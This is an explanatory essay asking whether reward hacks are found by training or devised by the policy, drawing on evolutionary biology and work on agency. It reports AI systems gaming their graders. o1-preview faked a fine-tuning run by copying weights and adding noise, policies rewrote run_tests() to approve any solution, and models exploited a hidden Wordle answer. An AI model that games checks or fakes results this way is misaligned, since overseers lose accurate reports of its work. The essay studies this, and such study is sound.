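# Reward hacks: found by training or devised by the policy?

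## What a reward hack is and two ways one can arise

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score without doing what the designers of its task intended. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts it after each round to make whatever scored well more likely. Designers have to turn what they want into something a computer can measure, and the measure is usually only a rough approximation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of unit tests, which are used to check that code works but can be passed by code that doesn't.

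OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The trained system steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide learning towards the real goal, and explained that adding it had changed which way of playing earned the most reward.

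The second case comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. In 2024 its researchers gave o1-preview, a language model from OpenAI, a script that fine-tunes another language model, which means training it a little further on new data. The task was to make the script run faster without changing what it does. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the resulting weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, must match the original result within a tolerance. After several failed attempts to speed up the script, o1-preview rewrote it to do no fine-tuning at all. The new script copied the weights of the reference model and added some random noise, which made the copy look like the product of a training run.

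Both systems scored in a way their designers had not wanted. The boat probably did not devise its route as a trick to get points, and the script alone is not enough evidence that o1-preview did.

### Terms

The *policy* is the trained system that chooses actions. In CoastRunners it was the program that steered the boat; in a language model it is the network with its current weights. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the starting input to the final score, and the weights do not change during it. One race is an episode, and so is o1-preview's whole attempt at the script, including its failed tries. An *update* changes the policy's weights between episodes to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The *grader* assigns the score. It can be a test suite, a program, a person, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict what people would prefer. A *reward hack*, or *exploit*,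 is behaviour that scores well with the grader without doing what the designers intended.

A *frozen policy* is one whose weights no longer change. o1-preview was frozen when METR tested it, and strictly speaking, nobody rewarded it for the script. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains in a footnote that it follows the common habit of calling any cheating on a task reward hacking, although models receive no reward for their scores on METR's evaluations. METR takes the behaviour there as evidence that the models learned to cheat in training. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how the models behaved after training.

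### How updates spread an exploit that no episode planned

OpenAI's post describes the boat's finished behaviour but not how training produced it. In the usual reconstruction, the policy steers almost at random early in training. In a few episodes the boat happens to enter the lagoon and hit a target or two, which earns slightly more than wandering elsewhere. The next update makes the actions in those episodes a little more likely. The boat then enters the lagoon more often and sometimes happens to turn while it is there, which earns more again. After enough updates, the policy circles every time. The policy doesn't need to plan to circle, or expect points, in any of these episodes. Rogero writes that simple algorithms found such hacks "more or less by accident", and that training then reinforced them because they scored well.

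An account of this kind is a *selection-level explanation*: the exploit exists because updates over many episodes reinforced behaviour that happened to score well. A simple rule shows how it works in numbers:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(learning rate × reward)

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and ∝ means that the results are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) call this rule Hedge, or exponential weights, and connect it with the equation that evolutionary game theory uses for natural selection. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) analyse natural policy gradient, a training method whose update has the same form but uses the expected total reward after an action instead of a single reward.

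The odds of the exploit against an honest attempt are the ratio of their probabilities. The rescaling affects both probabilities equally and cancels in this ratio, so each update multiplies the odds by exp(learning rate × reward advantage), where the reward advantage is the exploit's reward minus the honest attempt's. The log-odds of the exploit therefore rise by the same amount at every update, learning rate × reward advantage.

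In a made-up example, the exploit earns a reward of 1, the honest attempt earns 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The exploit starts in 0.1% of episodes, which is odds of 1 to 999 and log-odds of about −6.9. Each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds, so the exploit takes about 69 updates to reach log-odds of zero, which is 50%. It appears in 1% of episodes after 23 updates, 9% after 46, half after 69 and 91% after 92. Anyone watching the training run would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid takeover, even though every update changed the log-odds by the same amount. A sudden rise in cheating is therefore not evidence that the policy devised the exploit.

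The rule treats the reward of every possible behaviour as known, which makes rare exploits easier to reinforce than they are in real training. Real training learns only from episodes that occur. If an exploit occurs in 0.1% of episodes, a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing it. The exploit therefore takes about 16 batches on average to first appear, and training cannot reinforce it before then.

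A longer exploit is far less likely to appear by chance. Suppose an exploit needs three independent steps, the policy takes each of them 1% of the time, and no step earns reward alone. The complete exploit then appears about once in a million episodes, or once in roughly 15,600 batches. If each step did earn reward, the rule would raise its frequency from 1% to 50% in about 46 updates. The lack of reward for individual steps therefore hinders selection much more than the number of steps does.

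Ordinary policy gradient, the more common family of methods, is even slower to reinforce rare behaviour. As Hennes and colleagues point out, its standard form scales each step by the current probability of the action, so an action the policy hardly ever takes gains hardly anything from an update. In the illustration above, this would raise the number of updates needed to reach 50% from 69 to about 5,000. Methods now common for language models offset some of this. The one used in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) draws a group of episodes for the same problem, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If one episode in a group of 16 earns 1 by cheating and the other fifteen earn 0, the cheating episode's score becomes nearly 4 and each of the others becomes about −0.25. If all sixteen earn the same score, the group contributes nothing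 to the update, so an exploit is not reinforced on problems where the honest attempts succeed anyway.

Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning for customers, measured the climb directly in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company trained a small language model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly added reward whenever a story contained a certain word. The prompt didn't mention the word or the reward. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

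| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Updates until half contain it | Average rise in log-odds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at 100) | 0.06 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

If the simple rule held exactly, the last column would be constant. It is roughly constant for the two more common words and falls off for the rarer ones, as one would expect if the policy has to produce the behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. The low starting rates are rough, since 0.16% and 0.31% are what one and two hits in 640 stories would give, and the model has only a billion parameters. Still, this is a very clean selection-level case, because "Tuesday" spread even though the policy had no information from which to work out that the word was rewarded.

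How often a policy cheats at the start of training does not fully determine how soon cheating becomes common. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming exercises, most of them with the same loophole. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but never showed that function, so the policy could write its own version that approved any solution. They found that drawing more episodes per problem could make cheating reach half of all episodes sooner, as expected for a rare event, but some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach that point. Training that began with easy problems also shifted to cheating sooner than training with many other problem orders, possibly because the hard problems then came late and together, when few honest successes were left to compete with the exploit.

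### How a policy can devise an exploit within one episode

The other process needs no updates while it runs. A policy with fixed weights reads the task, looks through the files it can access, and forms an expectation about the score. For instance, it might expect that copying the reference model's weights and adding a little noise will keep it within the tolerance and take almost no running time. It then acts on that expectation. In this *episode-level explanation*, the exploit exists because the policy chose it during the episode as a means to an end it was pursuing.

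Under that explanation, the policy cheated through *means-end pursuit*, which takes more than producing some reasoning beforehand. Means-end pursuit is doing something because one expects it to bring about a certain outcome, and changing course when that expectation changes. If o1-preview copied the weights in this way, adding a credible note to the task files that the grader rejects copied weights should have led it to try something else. A policy that copies weights whenever it meets a slow fine-tuning script would copy them despite the note.

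Planning can also make long exploits much more likely. The figure of one in a million assumed that the three steps are independent. Suppose instead that the policy takes the first step, working out what the grader checks, in 1% of episodes, and that each later step then follows 90% of the time. The whole exploit now appears in 0.81% of episodes, or about once in 120. A frozen policy can therefore produce an exploit the first time it encounters a task, even if random variation would almost never produce that exploit. But the steps could also occur together because earlier updates had already reinforced the whole sequence on similar tasks.

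A policy that works out a hack within an episode may not see it immediately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play series of ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, with a memory that lasted from game to game and a hidden way to access the solution. The models that cheated often needed several games, with wins and losses, before they found the exploit, and once they had cheated they were much more likely to cheat again. Their weights never changed, and whatever they learned was stored in their memory, so trial and error that looks like training from the outside doesn't prove that weight updates produced the hack.

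Language models at least have the knowledge that such planning requires. METR observes that the CoastRunners system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it could not have known that it was exploiting anything. Recent models, by contrast, can describe what their designers want and which behaviour would count as cheating, and Rogero writes that many cases from 2026 look deliberate. But a policy that can explain why copying weights is cheating may still copy them out of something closer to habit, without using that knowledge.

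### Why the finished exploit may not show where it came from

The o1-preview script fits two explanations. The policy may have considered the grader, seen that a noisy copy would pass and written one. Or o1-preview may have met many programming tasks in training, sometimes scored by returning a stored answer instead of computing one, and now done the same in a new setting. Both explanations can account for the copying coming only after honest attempts had failed. That order seems to suggest planning, but training could also produce it if cheating was rewarded mainly on problems the policy could not solve, because updates would then have tied cheating to being stuck.

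METR found a case that suggests the hack came from training. On a task about programming contests, the policy often assumed it had the answers and tried to write code to read them, but there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like something that reward hacking in training might have instilled. That reading is reasonable, but a policy that was mistaken about where the answers were would have written the same code.

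Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning can show that training increases exploits without showing how. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models in which the second had received further training in reasoning. On average, it found more exploits after that training in all but one of its test environments. The paper leaves open whether the models had cheated in similar ways during training or had become more inclined to cheat after training on honest reasoning. In the second case, no update reinforced an exploit, so a selection-level explanation of the exploit itself would not apply.

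Elaborate behaviour is also a poor guide to how a hack arose. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", other words in the stories changed too: "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" declined. Prime Intellect thinks the model had moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better. A reader who saw only the finished stories might think the model had devised a clever way to work "Tuesday" in.

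Both processes can also contribute to one exploit. A policy may work out a trick in a single episode, and later updates will make the trick more likely, because an update raises the probability of a high-scoring episode whether luck or planning produced it. After thousands of episodes, the policy may perform the trick without working anything out, though the code would look the same as it did the first time.

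This raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether, when an exploit looks like the pursuit of an end by chosen means, the training process is pursuing that end, the policy is pursuing it within the episode, or both are. People who agree on every fact about a case can still disagree here, because they disagree about what it takes to pursue anything. The second is which observations, beyond the exploit itself, would differ depending on whether training updates had found the exploit or the policy had devised it.

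## The comparison with evolution and the individual organism

Biologists have long studied behaviour that looks purposeful in animals that probably have no idea of the purpose. The female digger wasp *Sphex* stings a cricket, which paralyses it without killing it, drags it into a burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies away. When the eggs hatch, the larvae have fresh food. Natural selection can produce this routine even if no wasp ever expects anything about her larvae. Some ancestral wasps happened to sting their prey in a way that paralysed it. Their larvae ate better than larvae whose food had rotted, so more of them grew up, and they inherited the tendency. Over many generations, such small differences add up to an elaborate routine.

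A test seems to confirm that the wasp does not understand what she is doing. Before dragging the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she fetches it back to the entrance and goes in again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that one wasp had done this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then made his version a standard example of mindless behaviour that passes for intelligence.

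The popular story leaves out most of the evidence. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported forty repetitions in 1879. But Fabre also found another colony of the same species in which the wasps stopped repeating the visit and dragged the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham could make a wasp of a different species repeat the visit only four to seven times. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann tried to move the prey of 31 wasps 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up searching for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be useful, since Brockmann thought it protected the wasp against prey getting stuck in the burrow.

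The corrected wasp story is a better guide to AI policies than the popular one. A policy that keeps using an exploit after it has stopped earning reward may be following a fixed routine, but one long run of repetitions is little evidence about other policies, or about the same policy on another day. Breaking out of the loop doesn't prove understanding either, because a wasp that changes her behaviour at the fifth attempt may have a second routine for prey that keeps moving.

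The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. An organism acts on it whenever circumstances trigger it, without working out what would leave the most descendants. People therefore use contraceptives and eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. Similarly, a policy may carry out behaviour that scored well in training without pursuing a score.

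Tooby and Cosmides's claim is compatible with organisms pursuing goals. A hungry person who plans a route to a bakery is pursuing food by means they chose, even though hunger exists because eating helped their ancestors reproduce. Likewise, a policy could devise ingenious ways to achieve something that correlated with reward in training, such as getting the tests to pass, without pursuing reward itself.

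### Dennett's Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett ranked creatures by where their trial and error takes place. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and selection removes the badly equipped ones. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries different acts during its life and repeats those with good consequences. Selection now works on its acts, and the creature survives most of its mistakes. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tries its options in an inner model of the world and acts on the one that does best there. It can avoid a mistake it has never made if its model is accurate enough.

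A policy in training is on the Skinnerian rung, because it produces varied behaviour and the updates strengthen what scores well. The policy that steered the boat in CoastRunners is on the Darwinian rung once frozen, because nothing that happens in one race can change how it steers in the next. A frozen language model can still reach the higher rungs. The models that played Wordle with a memory were Skinnerian, because they learned from the consequences of earlier games even though their weights stayed the same. A model that predicts how the grader would respond to several possible scripts before writing one is Popperian.

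The ladder therefore ranks processes, and one system can be on different rungs at different timescales. The rung for o1-preview's fake fine-tuning script depends on where the unsuccessful alternatives were eliminated. If the model ran several honest versions, saw them fail and then resorted to copying, those failures are only trial and error. To count as Popperian, the model must also have expected the noisy copy to pass before submitting it.

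### Selection, control and prediction

Dennett's ladder distinguishes trying things out from thinking ahead. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, draws a related distinction between having many attempts and having only one. The paper starts from the idea that an optimiser hits a small target among many possibilities. A selection process can try many candidates and get feedback on how good each one is, and only its final choice matters. Demski's examples include search algorithms and natural selection. A control process has only one path. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly every route and keep the best, so it steers by what its sensors detect on the way, and each turn affects which later turns are possible.

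Training is mostly a selection process, and it selects a controller. Thousands of bad races matter little to the designers as long as the final weights steer well, whereas within a race the boat has only one path. But exploits devised within an episode can't all be attributed to control alone, because a controller can have a selection process inside it. In one of Demski's cases, a chess program searches through many possible moves before making each real one. Part of o1-preview's single episode was also a selection process, since it could try several scripts before handing one in. Demski's thermostat is a controller that considers no alternatives, so showing that a policy steers towards a high score is not enough to show means-end pursuit.

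Demski also doubts that the distinction is sharp. Natural selection doesn't fit one proposed definition, that in selection only the end result counts, because it never reaches an end result and every generation has to survive. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than they are two kinds of system.

*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) draws a distinction closer to the one between selection-level and episode-level explanations. An entity may reliably reach an outcome because predictions about how to reach it guide its behaviour, as when a hacker finds a way into a secure system, or because selection has shaped its behaviour, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Many cases involve both. People who mistake selection for prediction tend to see intent where there is none, and they underestimate how much search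 went into a solution because they can't see much computation. The second error is easy to make with reward hacks, because a policy can produce an ingenious exploit with no visible reasoning if the search took place over thousands of earlier episodes.

The post's author adds that predictive optimisers also succeed in new situations, whereas selection produces things that generalise rather poorly. This distinction is too simple to test whether training found a reward hack or the policy devised it. Training on many kinds of task could reinforce a broad habit, such as looking for stored answers before starting work, which the policy would carry over to new tasks without predicting anything about the grader. A policy that does predict can also fail on a new task because its prediction is wrong.

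### Turner's argument about reward

If selection for fitness does not by itself make organisms pursue fitness, then updates that depend on reward may not make policies pursue reward. Turner (2022) made this case for reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and he argues that training will not generally produce one.

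Turner argues that, in the methods he discusses, reward determines how the weights change, and the policy need not represent it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. The updates strengthen whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at pressing it.

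Turner disputes the argument that training should produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He answers that the same reasoning would make humans fitness-maximisers, which they are not. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a policy gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

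Critics replied that the argument depends on the training method. A system that uses a model of its environment to look for the actions with the highest predicted reward does choose them for the reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without such a model. He had also asked in the essay why a policy early in training would think about reward at all, but language models have already learned from human writing what tests, graders and rewards are. In 2025 Turner acknowledged that he had missed this, and that reinforcement learning may well strengthen language models' thoughts about reward.

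*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect that it sometimes will. The paper defines a motivation as a pattern in the system that favours whatever actions it believes will lead to a certain outcome. A motivation to get reward does well on any task with a grader, so updates on very different tasks could all strengthen it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward is a simple goal, and that a policy which already has it needs no further reasoning to conclude that it should score well. These arguments don't show that any given policy seeks reward. Redwood's definition is also a model for predicting behaviour and doesn't specify a mechanism inside the network.

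Reward hacks weaken one part of Turner's argument. Once a test suite accepts a fake solution, reward still coincides with passing the tests but no longer with doing the intended task, and the updates reinforce the fake solution. A policy that rewrites run_tests() may be pursuing reward, pursuing a passed test or repeating something that worked before, and the training scores would be the same in all three cases.

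### Whether training resembles evolution or one animal's learning

*Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) treats evolution and learning as two forms of the same process. In natural selection, consequences for survival select traits in a species. In operant conditioning, the events that follow an act make an individual more or less likely to repeat it. Skinner called operant conditioning "selection in progress" because an observer can watch it happen. The two processes differ in what varies and what keeps the result, but on his account, an exploit that training updates reinforced is a product of selection under either comparison.

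| | Natural selection | One animal's learning | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Organisms in a population | The acts of one animal | Episodes produced by one network |
| What feedback changes | Which organisms leave offspring | The animal | The network's weights |
| How the change lasts | Offspring inherit genes | The animal retains it | Later episodes run on the new weights |
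| What acts afterwards | Descendants | The animal that learned | The updated network, normally with no memory of earlier episodes |

Training fits the learning column better on most rows. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich list the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Episodes vary and some score better, but an episode has no offspring. A high-scoring episode changes weights that all later episodes share, which is why rewarding "Tuesday" also changed how often Prime Intellect's model wrote "iron" and "seven". Skinner made a similar point about learning when he wrote that reinforced behaviour is transmitted only in the sense that it remains in the individual's repertoire.

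The rule that raises the odds of an exploit at each update has the same form as an equation for natural selection. This does not settle whether training is more like evolution or like learning in one organism, because the equation describes frequencies, and these can be frequencies of organisms in a population or of acts in one organism's repertoire. Some readers of *Optimisation* doubted that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, is a form of selection, since it has no pool of competing candidates. Others answered that gradient descent and natural selection both make local changes with little or no foresight. The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning, which compares sampled episodes, although they all come from the same policy.

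Other training methods are closer to evolution. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a network, score each copy and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. The copies briefly form a population. Developers who train several policies and release the one with the highest score also select among whole policies.

Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI with breeding, in which humans decide which animals reproduce. Their subject is competition among AI systems rather than updates within a training run, but the comparison is useful here because reward hacks show the limits of a breeder's control. They quote Darwin in *On the Origin of Species*: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Similarly, designers choose the grader, but training selects for what the grader detects. A grader that checks only whether the final weights are close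 enough to a reference will reward real fine-tuning and a disguised copy alike.

The comparison with an individual animal's learning is weakest on memory. A rat that has learned to press a lever may remember earlier presses, whereas a language model normally starts each episode with no record of earlier ones. In this respect, episodes resemble generations in evolution. Past trials shaped how the network works, as they did for the wasp, but the policy may have no information about why it behaves as it does.

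Skinner drew a stronger conclusion, that the consequences of learned behaviour are "not what the behavior is now for". Past consequences had shaped the behaviour, and he thought an appeal to purpose added nothing. Applied to policies, this view would rule out episode-level explanations from the start, which is hard to accept in general. If a frozen policy drops an exploit as soon as it reads that the grader now rejects it, the natural explanation is its expectation about the grader, since no new reinforcement has taken place. Skinner could reply that earlier training had reinforced obedience to such notices, so a single instance would not refute him.

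### Sober and Neander on what selection explains

Even if training is a form of selection, it may not explain why a particular policy cheats. The philosopher Elliott Sober raised this problem in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with the example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why all the children in the room can read at that level, but not why any one of them can, which depends on how that child learned. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains why a trait is common in a population, while inheritance and development explain why an individual has it.

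Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, objected in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) that selection can also help create traits. Complex traits arise in stages, and when selection makes an early stage common, the next stage has many more chances to appear. Selection therefore helps explain how the complete trait came to exist and, in Neander's view, why individuals have it. Sober defended his distinction in *Natural Selection and Distributive Explanation* (1995). Some philosophers who side with him argue that an organism with different parents would have been a different organism. If so, a different history of selection would have produced different organisms and could not have given the same organism different traits.

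Neander's point applies well to exploits that earn a little reward at every stage, as the boat's circling probably did. If each step of the one-in-a-million exploit described earlier had earned its own reward, all three steps would occur together in 12.5% of episodes once training had raised the probability of each to 50%.

Selection cannot help in this way when only the complete exploit earns any reward, because selection, as Skinner put it, "must wait upon variation" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52*, 2024). Updates can then explain why the exploit became common but not how the first complete instance arose. The policy might have produced it by luck or worked it out.

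Whether Sober's objection applies to training depends on what counts as the same policy. If a network remains the same policy while its weights change, an update is more like a reading lesson than an admission test, and the updates explain why this policy cheats. If every new set of weights is a new policy, training never changed the final policy. It explains why a cheating policy exists instead of an honest one, while the policy's own weights explain why it cheats. The first description seems more natural for ordinary training, because each update is usually small and leaves most of the network's abilities intact. The admission test is a better comparison when a developer trains ten policies separately and releases the one that scores highest. If that policy cheats, the developer's choice explains why users received a cheating policy, but not how it came to cheat.

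### Which verdicts depend on the comparison

The comparison matters most for whether an exploit is the policy's own. If training is like evolution, a reinforced exploit is like the wasp's routine, because a process outside the individual shaped it and the individual carries it out. If training is like an individual's learning, we can say that the policy learned to cheat, as we say that a rat learned to press a lever. Philosophers who follow Fred Dretske hold that a system has reasons for its behaviour only if its own learning shaped that behaviour. On their view, a policy can have reasons for a reinforced exploit only if training is like learning.

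The comparison does not show whether a policy pursued a high score during a particular episode. Evolution produced wasps that follow fixed routines, but also people who plan. Learning can give an animal a habit that it carries out whatever the result, or knowledge that it uses to get what it currently wants. Either kind of process could likewise produce a policy that follows routines or one that plans.

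A history of selection does not explain everything that a selected planner does. A model trained only on honest reasoning may still find exploits on new tasks. Its training updates would then explain why it can reason about graders, much as natural selection helps explain why people can plan a burglary. Explaining why the model chose to exploit a particular grader would still require describing how it used that ability during the episode.

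## The view that the training process is the goal-directed system

One way to tell which system is pursuing a goal is to change what the behaviour achieves and see which system adjusts. If circling in the lagoon stopped earning points, the finished CoastRunners policy would probably keep circling, while a new round of training would produce different behaviour. This is the main reason for attributing the goal to the training process.

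In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a formal test. They call goal-directed systems "agents" and define them roughly as systems whose policy would change if their actions had different effects on the world. A policy here is any rule for choosing actions, such as a firm's rule for setting prices. A firm that wants profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

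An earlier proposal counted something as an agent if its behaviour could be described more briefly by naming an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this considers only the system's actual behaviour, so it could count the rock as an agent. Their own test also requires that the system would have behaved differently if its actions had led to different outcomes.

### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it.

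The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are *object-level variables*, which take a new value each time the mouse runs. Each one has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the others. The three mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, how slippery the ice is and the probability that the cheese is in each location.

Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The same calculation gives the best choice for other kinds of ice and other odds on the cheese.

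| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An experimenter can change the ice or the cheese before or after the mouse settles on its rule. In a *pre-policy intervention*, the change comes before, and the mouse knows about it, perhaps because it has already run many times in the changed world. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will go left. In a *post-policy intervention*, the change comes after, and the mouse doesn't know about it, so it still goes right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. A post-policy intervention can't show whether the mouse is an agent, because even a mouse that wants cheese has no chance to adapt.

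The test can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the cheese to turn up equally often wherever the mouse is. A mouse that wants cheese will then ignore changes in the ice, because its position was only a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues also require that the mouse stop responding to changes in the cheese if its choice no longer affects anything. This excludes systems whose behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to its effects.

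### Thermostats, trained policies and the processes that make them

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. Designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Most trained policies would behave differently only after retraining in the changed environment, so the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally is not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

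The boat fits this account well. Suppose the developers start awarding points for progress round the course instead of for targets, and nothing the policy can observe reveals the change. The frozen policy will make the same turns and score badly. Training under the new rule would reinforce progress round the course, as long as some early episodes made progress. So training, rather than the frozen policy, kept the exploit matched to the old scoring rule, whereas the rock fit the pipe by coincidence.

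The same test shows that the score is the end and hitting targets is only a means. While targets earn points, training responds to anything that changes how steering leads to hitting them. If targets stopped earning points, training would stop responding to such changes. This is compatible with Turner's argument that training on reward need not produce a policy that pursues reward. The whole process can be directed at reward even if the policy it produces only likes hitting targets or has no preferences.

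The result depends on where retraining starts. A policy with random weights tries many things, some of which may score under the new rule. But the finished policy may circle in every episode and earn nothing. No episode then scores better than another, so the updates have nothing to reinforce and the boat keeps circling. The system that adapts is therefore training with enough variation in behaviour, since the update rule alone may not be enough.

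### A language model that reads about the change

The conclusion that frozen policies aren't goal-directed depends on the assumption that they can't adapt. This assumption is reasonable for the boat but much less so for a language model. Suppose a policy usually replaces run_tests() with a version that approves any solution, and we now tell it in the prompt that the grader uses its own copy of the tests and fails any solution that replaces them. If the policy then solves the problem honestly, its behaviour has changed because its actions now have different effects, even though its weights are the same.

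Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents for a very similar reason. People usually adapt when someone tells them that the consequences of their actions have changed, and natural language makes it easy to tell them. If this is enough to make people agents, it seems it should also be enough for a language model that responds in the same way. Kenton and colleagues say only that learned policies are not agents "in general", which leaves room for exceptions.

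A related problem came up in the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*. One commenter objected that humans and other systems capable of reflection can switch policies after a single event, so it is risky to assume that a policy stays the same within one interaction. Replying to another comment, one of the paper's authors said that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex, like the thermostat, therefore inherits its agency from the process that made it. The author contrasted such systems with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. By this distinction, the boat's policy inherits its agency from training, while a language model that responds appropriately to news about its grader has some agency of its own.

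Three of the paper's authors later helped write *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), in which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. They also use Dennett's category of *Gregorian* creatures, which learn from others and sit above Popperian creatures on his ladder. They think language models probably belong in this category, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

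By this measure, training and a frozen language model can both adapt, but to different changes. The model may respond within one episode, whereas training may need hundreds of updates. Training can respond to an unannounced change because the scores change, while the model can respond only to what it can find out during the episode, such as from its prompt or an error message.

A defender of the original verdict could reply that the policy hasn't adapted. On this view, the policy is a fixed function from prompts to outputs, and the notice about the grader is an input to it, just as a room's temperature is an input to a thermostat. The policy always had the rule "replace the tests unless the prompt says this will fail", and the notice triggered the exception. This reply is consistent, but it would also imply that people don't adapt, since we could describe a person as following a very complicated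 rule that maps everything they hear to everything they do.

The formal test cannot settle the dispute by itself. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with a different mouse, which can observe where the cheese is before it moves. If the modeler treats the cheese's location as an ordinary object-level variable, the 2022 algorithm finds no agent. If the modeler treats it as a mechanism variable, the algorithm finds one, although the causal model is essentially the same. They point out that Kenton and colleagues never defined what makes a variable a mechanism. The notice in the prompt raises the same problem. If it counts as something the policy observes, the policy has followed its old rule, but if it counts as a change to the grader that the policy knows about, the policy has adapted.

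In the online discussion, the paper's author suggested that repetition can supply the missing definition. When the same game is played many times, the mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next. This works for the boat, where each race is a round. It is less clear how this applies to the language models that played ten games of Wordle with a memory. If a round is a whole episode, those models had a fixed rule throughout, but if it is one game, their way of playing changed between rounds and they could pass the test without any updates.

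Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency needs choices of this kind. For example, take a policy that always responds to the same input with the same action. The policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, and fixed if only a change in the mapping from inputs to outputs counts. They also argue that there are often several reasonable places to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings, and this choice decides whether training is part of the system.

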